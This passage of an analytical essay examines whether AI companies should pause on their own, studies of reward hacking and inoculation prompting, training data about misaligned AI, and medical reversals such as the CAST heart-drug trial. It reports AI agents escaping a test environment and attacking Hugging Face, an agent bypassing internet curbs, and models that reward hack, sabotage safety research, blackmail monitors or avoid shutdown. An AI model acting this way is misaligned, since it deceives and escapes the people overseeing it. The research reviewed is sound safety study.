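Critics can point out that Anthropic learned nothing new about racing between 2023 and 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, helped to develop the idea of such policies. In its 2023 post introducing them, which Karnofsky quotes, METR warned that they might increase risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones rushed ahead, but Anthropic still made its promise.

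METR had also proposed letting a company keep going if it thought its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways to prevent the danger, including intensive campaigning for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must disclose significant risks and report on its efforts to bring about regulation, but it doesn't have to exhaust the alternatives first.

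Karnofsky replied that METR's remedy assumed a clear moment at which a company would know that its models were dangerous. He expects a long period in which nobody can show convincingly that the risk is either low or high. A company that warned of danger during that period might look deluded, while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. He also said he had not expected people to treat the first policy as a fixed commitment, and would have wanted a much less ambitious one if he had. This explains his change of mind, but it also implies that the main argument against pausing alone was available from the start.

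The argument also favours the company that makes it. Karnofsky acknowledged that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", and the revision removed that danger. As with nanotechnology, any developer that believes itself more careful than its rivals can use the same reasoning. The reasoning may still be correct, but outsiders have good reason to want independent evidence that the company is more careful.

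Another objection is that a promise that lapses under competition can't build trust, because rivals need to rely on it when competition is fierce. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of pausing too if it expects the pause to last, but only a 20% chance if it expects the careful firm to resume as soon as it falls behind. In the earlier example, the pause reduces the total risk to 19% in the first case and raises it to 24.4% in the second. A company that withdraws one promise may therefore make its next pause harmful.

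Karnofsky answered that nobody should have trusted the old promise much. He didn't believe any leading AI company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy, and he thought abandoning the promise at the last moment would do more damage than revising it early. He also thought regulators should hear that companies couldn't keep the risk low without them. One commenter had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was more saddened that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility for getting governments to regulate.

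He thought pausing alone might be the best way to sound an alarm if the evidence and the politics were right, but he doubted that anyone could specify those circumstances in advance. He also suggested that the leader of a race is in the best position to propose a draw, so a company that falls behind by pausing may lose some of its power to persuade the others.

### Calls to slow down together

Within months, many people inside the leading companies were asking for a way to slow down together. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, on 4 June 2026. In late July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to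 slow AI* reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch, including chief executives and chief scientists. It soon had more than 1,200.

The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. In their view, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". But the blogger Zvi emphasised in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they weren't asking for an immediate slowdown. The letter is good evidence that many employees would welcome coordination, but signing it didn't commit any company to follow a rival that stopped.

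In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now considered models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the terms used for the overhang, he believed a year of safety work on existing systems had become much more valuable.

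Amodei gave two reasons for urgency. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on other companies and governments, so the essay was consistent with the policy change in February.

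Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed the industry should slow its pace and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk, who now runs the AI developer xAI, endorsed the call. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call. The governments did not support it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

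### Pauses that companies made

OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company meant to release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. In September an agent bypassed its internet restrictions during training, and the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

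OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters (2026) reported this, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The delay would last at least six weeks, and Anthropic would extend it if the work wasn't finished. Small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Amodei still considered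 a complete halt hard to achieve and undesirable.

The company also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every leading developer.

Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause alone, Anthropic delayed a major training run by six weeks on its own. The two decisions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because six weeks is much shorter than the years Karnofsky feared and could be worthwhile even if no rival follows, as in the example of the short delay. But Amodei, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), called Anthropic's delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

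*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, questioned how anyone could verify the delay. Outsiders never saw the original date and won't see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The post did give one reason to believe that the schedule had changed. In October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares began trading eleven days before the essay appeared, so the announcement may also have served to impress investors.

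### How likely rivals are to follow

The year's events suggest that companies readily copy safety measures that require little sacrifice. OpenAI matched the promise to admit evaluators soon after Amodei made it. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own after it published its first policy. But a company can publish a framework or admit evaluators without falling behind its competitors, so neither case is much evidence about *q* for a long pause.

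OpenAI gave up more by pausing, but it was reacting to failures in its own systems, not following a competitor. This matters because *q* measures how a rival responds to the careful firm's decision. The table extends the earlier example with a case in which only the rival pauses and its chance of being first falls to 10%.

| | Careful firm continues | Careful firm pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Rival continues | 20% | 28% |
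| Rival pauses | 12% | 10% |

Suppose the rival will pause with some fixed probability whatever the careful firm does. A pause by the careful firm then reduces the risk by 2 percentage points if the rival also pauses and increases it by 8 if the rival continues. Pausing therefore helps only if the rival's probability of pausing is above 80%, compared with 44% when the rival's decision depends on the careful firm's. Evidence that companies pause after their own accidents is thus a weaker reason to pause than evidence that they pause because others do.

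In the weeks after the report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Google released four Gemini 4 models, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Neither company appears to have held back products because of OpenAI's restraint. But a release mostly reflects training already finished, so it doesn't show whether either company slowed its next training run. Google's releases also came before Anthropic announced its delay, so they can't have been a response to it.

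Nobody has yet tried the pause in the worked example, in which a leading company stops for long enough to lose its place and its rivals know about the pause and can verify it. A short delay can't show how rivals would respond to that. They might match a six-week pause because they would lose little, but refuse to match a year. Or they might ignore six weeks because it hardly affects them, but join a longer pause if a leading company gave up a fortune to make it.

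*q* also differs between rivals. Axios describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, but both would prefer to stop together. Karnofsky rejects this description because some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. If they prefer the race to a joint pause, even a credible offer to stop together won't persuade them. A pause is also less likely to work when there are more rivals. If each of three rivals has an independent 70% chance of following, and one that continues is enough to make the pause fail, the chance that it works is 0.7³, or about 34%.

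A law could replace this guesswork for the companies it covers, and embedded evaluators could check that they comply. But the law wouldn't bind developers in other countries. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by 90 days, and Chinese developers didn't slow down, two waits would use up a six-month lead.

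## Two reversals tested in the laboratory

Researchers can train the same model twice, changing only a single instruction or a small part of the text it learns from, and compare the results. They can't rerun the AI race to see what difference a lone pause would make. In 2025 and 2026 they ran such comparisons for two practices that sound harmless: telling a model not to cheat, and writing about how AI might turn on people.

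### Telling a model not to cheat

Reward hacking is scoring well without doing the task that the score is meant to measure. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. For example, a coding model scored by automatic tests may pass them with a program that doesn't solve the problem. The obvious precaution is to tell the model not to reward hack.

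In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from the company's own training that could be passed by cheating. In one version the prompt described ways to cheat, and in another the models had already read documents about them. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals.

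Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues had found it earlier in 2025, in models they trained to write insecure code without telling the user. Those models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

The most reliable remedy Anthropic tried was to permit the cheating. In this method, called inoculation prompting, developers add a sentence to the training prompts saying that the shortcut is acceptable, then remove it after training. The models still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to other misbehaviour.

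In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open-weights model. They used 103 coding problems with faulty tests that an honest solution would fail. They then scored each model's wider misbehaviour from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, including whether it would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for an offence. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while those that learned with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

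The proposed explanation is that models have read a lot of text in which people who cheat are also untrustworthy in other ways. When a model cheats against its developers' wishes and scores well, training strengthens a general tendency to act like such a person. If the prompt allows cheating, a model that writes the same program is following instructions, so training doesn't strengthen that tendency. Similarly, a poker player can bluff without becoming a liar outside the game, because the rules allow bluffing.

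Some evidence for this comes from a simpler kind of training, in which models imitate written examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on solutions that cheated. They found that asking for such solutions in the training prompts made the models cheat less once the request was removed. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. In four of five cases, instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to protect better against it (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90). But the method can be sensitive to wording. One instruction, which told the model to treat a user's answer as correct, became much less effective when its first word was changed from "Behave" to "Respond".

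### When a prohibition does harm

Permitting a model to cheat is better than forbidding it only if the prohibition would fail often enough. Suppose a model scores 10 for misbehaviour if it never learns to cheat, 12 if it learns with permission and 30 if it learns against orders. If a model with permission is certain to learn to cheat, its score is 12. If a model told not to cheat learns to anyway with probability *p*, its expected score is 10 + 20*p*, so permission is better only when *p* is above 10%.

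For models that can find the shortcuts, *p* seems to be high. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) described the shortcuts to four openly available models and explicitly asked the models not to use them. All four learned to use the shortcuts under most of the training settings.

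But the same study casts doubt on the 30. In four runs that the researchers picked for especially bad behaviour, the average rate of misbehaviour was only 4.0% to 6.4%, and much of it came from a single test in each run. The largest model hardly got worse. Some models that had learned about the shortcuts from documents misbehaved more, averaging up to 12.8%, but the effect wasn't consistent.

Jose and Stastny point out that inoculation had no measurable benefit in these experiments. Models that were asked to cheat even had the highest average rate of misbehaviour, although commenters on Golechha and colleagues' LessWrong post gave this little weight because the margins of error were wide. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two models, one of them the largest in the AI Security Institute's study, learned to cheat but showed essentially no bad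 behaviour on tests of character.

If cheating doesn't spread in a particular model, permission to cheat prevents little, and its side effects matter more. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when someone asked it to. Inoculation may therefore do net good in one model and net harm in another, and nobody yet knows which features of a model or its training determine the result.

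### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

Even where inoculation works, it may hide the bad behaviour instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained inoculated models by imitation on three sets of bad examples. The models behaved well on standard questions, but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the ones used in training. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger the misbehaviour. For example, a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, reports that telling a model "You write secure code" could bring out the misbehaviour it had learned from insecure code.

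The problem was smaller when models learned from their own answers, or from examples that included reasoning, but it didn't disappear. Those conditions are closer to the reinforcement learning Anthropic used, so the original result may be less vulnerable than the imitation experiments suggest. Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation can be worth using, because it also reduced misbehaviour on prompts similar to those used in training. Developers could look for the dangerous prompts before release. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that revived the most bad behaviour put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced, and that this similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than its wording did.

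Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, by putting a message that protected it in the prompt into its training text instead. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults, then let it learn to cheat. The documents had worked by the usual tests, since the model's answers favoured reward hacking even when challenged. But its wider misbehaviour got worse, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that were not trained on such documents.

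The researchers suspect that the documents meant to break the model's existing link between cheating and bad character strengthened it instead. In a further experiment, documents linked reward hacking to a style of ethical reasoning that the model did not already strongly associate with it. Those documents did steer the model's later behaviour as intended. The result comes from one model and one set of tasks, and a much larger set of documents might break the original link.

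Anthropic has already used inoculation prompting in training its commercial models, so this reversal has changed practice. But the experiments can't show how companies will respond to having this remedy. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, repairing the faulty tests also kept misbehaviour low, and it didn't teach the model to cheat. If a company spent less on finding faults in its tests because it could permit cheating instead, its models might behave well towards people but still do their work badly.

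### Whether warnings make AI more dangerous

The worry about documents extends to everything people write about AI. Developers train language models on text from the internet, including novels about murderous computers and essays like Yudkowsky's. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that a model trained to predict text about powerful AIs with bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. If he is right, people who publish warnings about misaligned AI may be making it more likely.

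In the comments on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, a reader suggested training a small model on Yudkowsky's writing to see if it got worse. Someone replied that similar evidence already existed, and that a more interesting test would be to scatter such text through a model's original training data.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first model got ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of terms to find most discussion of AI, as well as passages about sinister non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000, and replaced these with other text. The third and fourth got ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behaved badly or well, respectively, in high-stakes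 situations. These documents made up about 1% of the total.

They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios involving matters such as deception and avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503. The table gives the share of bad choices before any further training.

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
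|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of bad AI raised the share of bad choices by six percentage points, but only in scenarios that resembled the stories. Removing text about AI from the training data had a larger and more general effect, which better supports Turner's worry. But the filter flagged about 9% of the text in the main stage of training, and it removed science fiction and ordinary discussion of AI along with the warnings, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from people who write about the risks. The filtered model may also have had too little information about such situations to predict what the bad choice would achieve.

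The stories of good behaviour had by far the largest effect. Many of them describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they discuss the danger openly. On this evidence, adding more text about AI that rejects harmful actions works much better than avoiding the subject of dangerous AI.

### What survived later training

Before releasing a model, companies train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Tice and colleagues did the same with their models and told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on ordinary text still chose badly in 34% of the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the one trained with added stories of good AI.

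After further training, the model given added stories of bad AI chose badly less often than the one given ordinary text, even though the stories had made it worse before that training. One possible reason is that further training can more easily suppress behaviour that the model has learned to represent clearly. Timing also mattered, because the harm lasted in some versions where the researchers added the stories only late in the original training.

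These comparisons rest on one training run for each kind of text, and a choice between two written options is a crude measure of what a model would do with real tools. Tice and colleagues also found that the good stories didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested a larger and more modern model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good AI, another on the same number about bad AI, and a third on neither, then taught all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems. On Tice's questions, the copy trained on good AI did best and the copy trained on bad AI did worst, as expected, though the gaps were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the first two copies mostly did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On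 one test, the copy trained on bad AI did best. When the models carried out tasks as agents, their averages didn't differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make a model more alert to questions of good conduct, whichever way the story ends. If so, warnings about AI could even help slightly. But the company called its results preliminary and used only about 340 million tokens of these documents. It also left out safety training to isolate their effect, so the models differed from anything it would release.

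A small amount of later training can also override what a model has read. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships, then on 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. Stories about bad AI and stories about good AI may both be this easy to override, though an invented charter is a weak comparison for ideas about AI that recur across the internet.

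### From a model's answers to a writer's decision

Suppose that the six-point rise is real, lasts through later training and grows in proportion to the amount of text. An essay of 5,500 tokens is a millionth of the roughly 5.5 billion tokens of stories that produced the rise, so it would raise the share of bad choices by 0.000006 percentage points. The true relationship may not be proportional, and the warnings of a whole movement add up to far more than one essay. But this harm would outweigh the good a single writer expects from an essay only if that good were very small.

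Developers can also remove the harm without asking anyone to stop writing, because they choose their models' training text. In Tice's experiment, filtering lowered scores by about one percentage point on average across seven tests of general ability, and adding good stories lowered them by two to four. Such a side effect is therefore a stronger reason for developers to change their training text than for authors to stay silent. Turner himself told Transformer, for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that self-fulfilling misalignment was "pretty hypothetical".

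These experiments estimate only *h*, the harm that warnings do as a side effect. The warnings' intended benefit, *b*, depends on whether researchers, companies and governments read them and act more carefully, which no one can measure by training a model.

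## Medical treatments that turned out to harm

Doctors can measure a treatment's benefits and side effects together by giving it to some patients, withholding it from others and counting the deaths in each group. The thousands of comparisons they have made provide some evidence of how often a sensible plan does harm. In one of the best-known cases, two heart drugs had the effect doctors prescribed them for but more than doubled the death rate.

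### From fewer extra heartbeats to fewer deaths

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. By the 1980s, researchers had found that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, even after allowing for how well their hearts pumped. Cardiologists suspected that an extra beat could trigger a fatal heart rhythm. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives.

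This reasoning uses the number of extra beats as a surrogate outcome, which doctors measure in place of the outcome they care about. A portable recorder can show within days whether a drug has reduced the extra beats, but finding out whether it reduces deaths takes many patients and many months. Surrogates serve the same purpose as Bostrom's signposts, and they are useful only if improving the surrogate also improves the final outcome.

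*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the two drugs for life-threatening rhythm disorders and some milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors also prescribed them widely to suppress harmless-looking extra beats. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them.

### The trial

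The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, run by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats reduced deaths. According to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

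Each patient first tried the drugs openly, to see whether one of them worked. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients (75%). The researchers then randomly assigned these 1,727 patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. Including only patients who had responded tested the theory under the most favorable conditions. It also meant that the drugs could not look good merely because healthier patients responded better to them.

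In April 1989 an independent safety board examined the deaths so far and was surprised to find far more among the patients taking encainide or flecainide. The researchers stopped giving patients either drug. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised the final totals, which include slightly more patients. The average follow-up in both reports was ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
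| Deaths in the 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths in the 1991 report | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
| Of these, from disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| From other causes | 3 | 5 |

In the final figures, the difference is 4.8 percentage points, or one extra death for every 21 people treated. The increase in the death rate was 2.5-fold in the 1989 report, with a margin of error from 1.6-fold to 4.5-fold, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

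A doctor treating patients one at a time would probably have missed this. Among 20 such patients, he would expect fewer than two deaths with the drugs and about one without them, and he could easily blame a death on the original heart attack. He would also have had little warning, because fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances severe enough to end treatment were about equally common in the two groups.

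The researchers continued to test a third drug, moricizine, because the early results showed no significant increase in deaths. But in the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an account of both phases, explains that the researchers stopped the test early because of these deaths and because a long-term benefit had become very unlikely.

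### Which step failed

Frequent extra heartbeats did identify patients at higher risk, and the drugs did suppress them. The mistake was to conclude that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. Extra beats might be only a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would leave the damage untreated. Or they might cause some deaths, but the drugs might cause more in other ways.

The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does limit how much suppression could have helped. In the placebo group, 16 of 743 patients (2.2%) died from a disturbed rhythm. Even if extra beats had caused all those deaths and the drugs had prevented every one, the benefit *b* would have been only 2.2 percentage points. Doctors were therefore accepting an unknown danger for a benefit that was small at best. Since the net effect was a loss of 4.8 points, the drugs' other effects must have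 done between 4.8 and 7 points of harm, *h*.

The final report did not explain the additional deaths. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* compares two kinds of heart attack. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after the kind that tends to leave more living muscle at risk of losing its blood supply again, and by 1.7 after the other kind. This suggests that the drugs were most dangerous when part of the heart was short of blood. The explanation is plausible, but the figures for each group of patients are less reliable than the overall result.

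Beta blockers, which slow the heart, also show that extra beats were a poor guide to survival. Maloney noted that they improved survival in patients with irregular rhythms after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to the number of extra beats. A doctor who chose drugs by how well they suppressed those beats could therefore have rejected a beta blocker and prescribed a drug that increased the risk of death.

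A treatment can also improve a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, without changing how long patients live. When bowel cancer spreads to the liver, delivering chemotherapy through the liver's own artery shrinks more tumours than delivering it through a vein. But in a trial of 290 patients, median survival was 14.7 months with delivery through the artery and 14.8 months with delivery through a vein.

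The trial's result applies to a particular group of patients. The Food and Drug Administration left encainide and flecainide approved for immediately life-threatening disorders, where the possible benefit was much larger. Guidelines later warned against flecainide for people with many other kinds of heart disease. Two recent reviews, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, argue that these warnings went beyond the evidence. The trial included only survivors of heart attacks, in an era when few of them had their blocked arteries reopened. But researchers excluded people with other heart diseases from later trials, so there is little direct evidence that flecainide is safe for them.

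### How often established treatments fail

A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than what it replaced, or worse. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) looked for examples in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 363 tested one already in use. Of those 363, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice, 138 (38%) supported it and 79 were inconclusive.

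Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to *JAMA* and the *Lancet* for 2003 to 2017, and to the *New England Journal* for 2011 to 2017. Two reviewers independently classified each of 3,017 randomised trials. They set aside 1,373 trials of new practices, leaving 1,644 trials of established ones. Of these, 415 seemed to be reversals. The researchers kept 396 and dropped the other 19 because a systematic review, which combines the available trials, had reached the opposite conclusion.

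That left 396 reversals, or 24% of the trials of established practices. The paper's figure of 13% is lower because it also counts trials of new practices, which could not produce a reversal. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or the researchers found no review.

Later counts are lower still. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices in three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, or 13%. Steven Novella, the editor of the blog Science-Based Medicine, describes another 2021 study, which checked 408 summaries of trials relevant to primary care and found that later evidence had overturned 35 of them, or 9%. This second figure measures how often the conclusions of trials fail, which is slightly different from how often established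 practices fail, because many of those practices never had a trial behind them.

*Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) also compared medical claims with later research. It examined 45 highly cited studies that reported an effective treatment. Later research contradicted seven of them, found weaker effects for another seven and confirmed 20, and the other 11 remained largely unchallenged. Five of the six studies without random assignment were contradicted or had exaggerated the effect, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. The case for suppressing extra heartbeats had also rested on a pattern among patients who had not been randomly assigned.

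### Separating harm from no effect

None of these counts measures how often a practice did harm. Prasad and colleagues defined a reversal as a practice "no better than a lesser therapy", and the later searches used similar definitions. These definitions count a pill that does nothing the same as a pill that kills people, though only the second is a sign reversal. Separating the two in the published totals requires going back to the individual trials.

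Herrera-Perez and colleagues do summarise 20 of their reversals, which makes a rough division possible:

- In four cases, patients did worse on an important outcome. A machine that compresses the chest after a cardiac arrest, for instance, left 3.1% of patients with good brain function when they left hospital, compared with 7.5% after compressions by hand.
- In three, the practice made no difference to its intended outcome but caused complications. Compression stockings didn't prevent blood clots after a stroke, and 5% of the patients who wore them had adverse events, compared with 1% of the others.
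- One, hormone therapy after the menopause, had a complicated mixture of benefits and risks.
- The remaining 12 showed no clear difference.

So between four and eight of the 20 did some harm, depending on how strictly one counts. But the researchers chose these examples to cover many branches of medicine, not at random. Even in a random sample, four in 20 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

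A finding of "no clear difference" can also miss a real benefit or harm. One of the 12 is breast screening for women in their forties. In the trial, women offered screening had a 17% lower death rate from breast cancer, with a margin of error from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. This counts as a reversal because the trial did not establish a benefit, but a worthwhile benefit is well within the margin.

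Two of the 20 examples concern the same operation, coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart, so a count of trials would include it once as harmful and once as ineffective. In a trial of 2,203 patients, those who had the operation were 28% more likely to die within five years than those whose surgeons stopped the heart. A trial of 4,752 patients found almost no difference between the two methods in a combined measure of deaths and complications.

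### New treatments against old ones

Trials of new treatments give a better count of harm, because some researchers have recorded whether each result favoured the new treatment or its comparison. Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues did this for cancer trials that the US National Cancer Institute sponsored between 1955 and 2000. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Dent and Raftery, 2011) applied the method to 51 trials funded by a British public programme. The programme publishes every trial it funds, so journals couldn't select the surprising ones.

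| Result | US cancer trials (654 comparisons) | British trials (85 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| New treatment significantly better | 27% | 19% |
| New treatment significantly worse | 7% | 5% |
| No important difference | 2% | 22% |
| Inconclusive | 64% | 54% |

The new treatment was significantly worse in 45 of the American comparisons and four of the British ones. With so few British cases, the true British share could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. In both sets, the new treatment was worse in about one in five of the comparisons that found a significant difference.

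Some of those losses are probably due to chance. By the usual statistical standard, about 2.5% of trials comparing two equally good treatments will wrongly show the new one to be worse, which could account for up to 16 of the 45 American cases. But more than half the comparisons were inconclusive, and some of those treatments may have done harm that the trials were too small to detect.

In 72 of the 85 British comparisons, both groups received an active treatment, so a new treatment could do worse than the old one because of *d*, the value of what it displaced, and still be better than no treatment. The heart drugs, by contrast, failed because of *h*.

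### Which treatments get tested

Researchers rarely choose practices to test at random. Novella points out that when they think an established practice needs a trial, they usually have some reason to doubt it. Ethics committees expect this, since it would be wrong to withhold a treatment that everyone knows works.

Trials that focus on doubtful practices can greatly overstate the share of all practices that are harmful. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that doctors use 1,000 practices. They doubt 100, of which 30 are harmful, and trust the other 900, of which 18 are harmful. In total, 48 practices, or 4.8%, are harmful. If researchers test 80 of the doubtful practices and 20 of the trusted ones, they should expect about 24 of the 100 tested, or 24%, to be harmful.

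Journals can add to the distortion by preferring surprising results, which may help explain why the share of reversals was highest in a single prestigious journal. But this preference may be weaker than it seems, because many standard treatments have never had a proper trial, so confirming that one works can also be newsworthy.

Other kinds of selection hide failures. Companies have little reason to pay for a trial that could discredit a product they already sell. Haslam and colleagues found that industry helped fund 41% of the trials behind the cancer reversals, compared with 78% of cancer trials in general. They also cite an estimate that 60% of negative trials are never published. A trial designed to detect a benefit may be too short or too small to reveal a rare or delayed harm.

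Harris and Buchbinder give a very different estimate in *How doctors are betraying the Hippocratic oath*: around 30% of medical care is ineffective and another 10% is harmful. These are shares of the care that patients receive, so one common treatment can count for more than a hundred rare ones. They can't be compared directly with shares of tested practices.

### A range for true reversals

We can estimate the share of tested practices that did harm by multiplying the share that failed by the share of failures that were harmful. The table combines the three counts of medical reversals with three assumptions about the second share. The lowest assumption comes from the American cancer trials, where 9% of the results that did not significantly favour the new treatment significantly favoured the old one. The other two come from the strict and the generous readings of the 20 examples.

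| Share of failures that did harm | Cancer journals (13% failed) | Three general journals (24% failed) | *New England Journal*, 2001–2010 (40% failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 20% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
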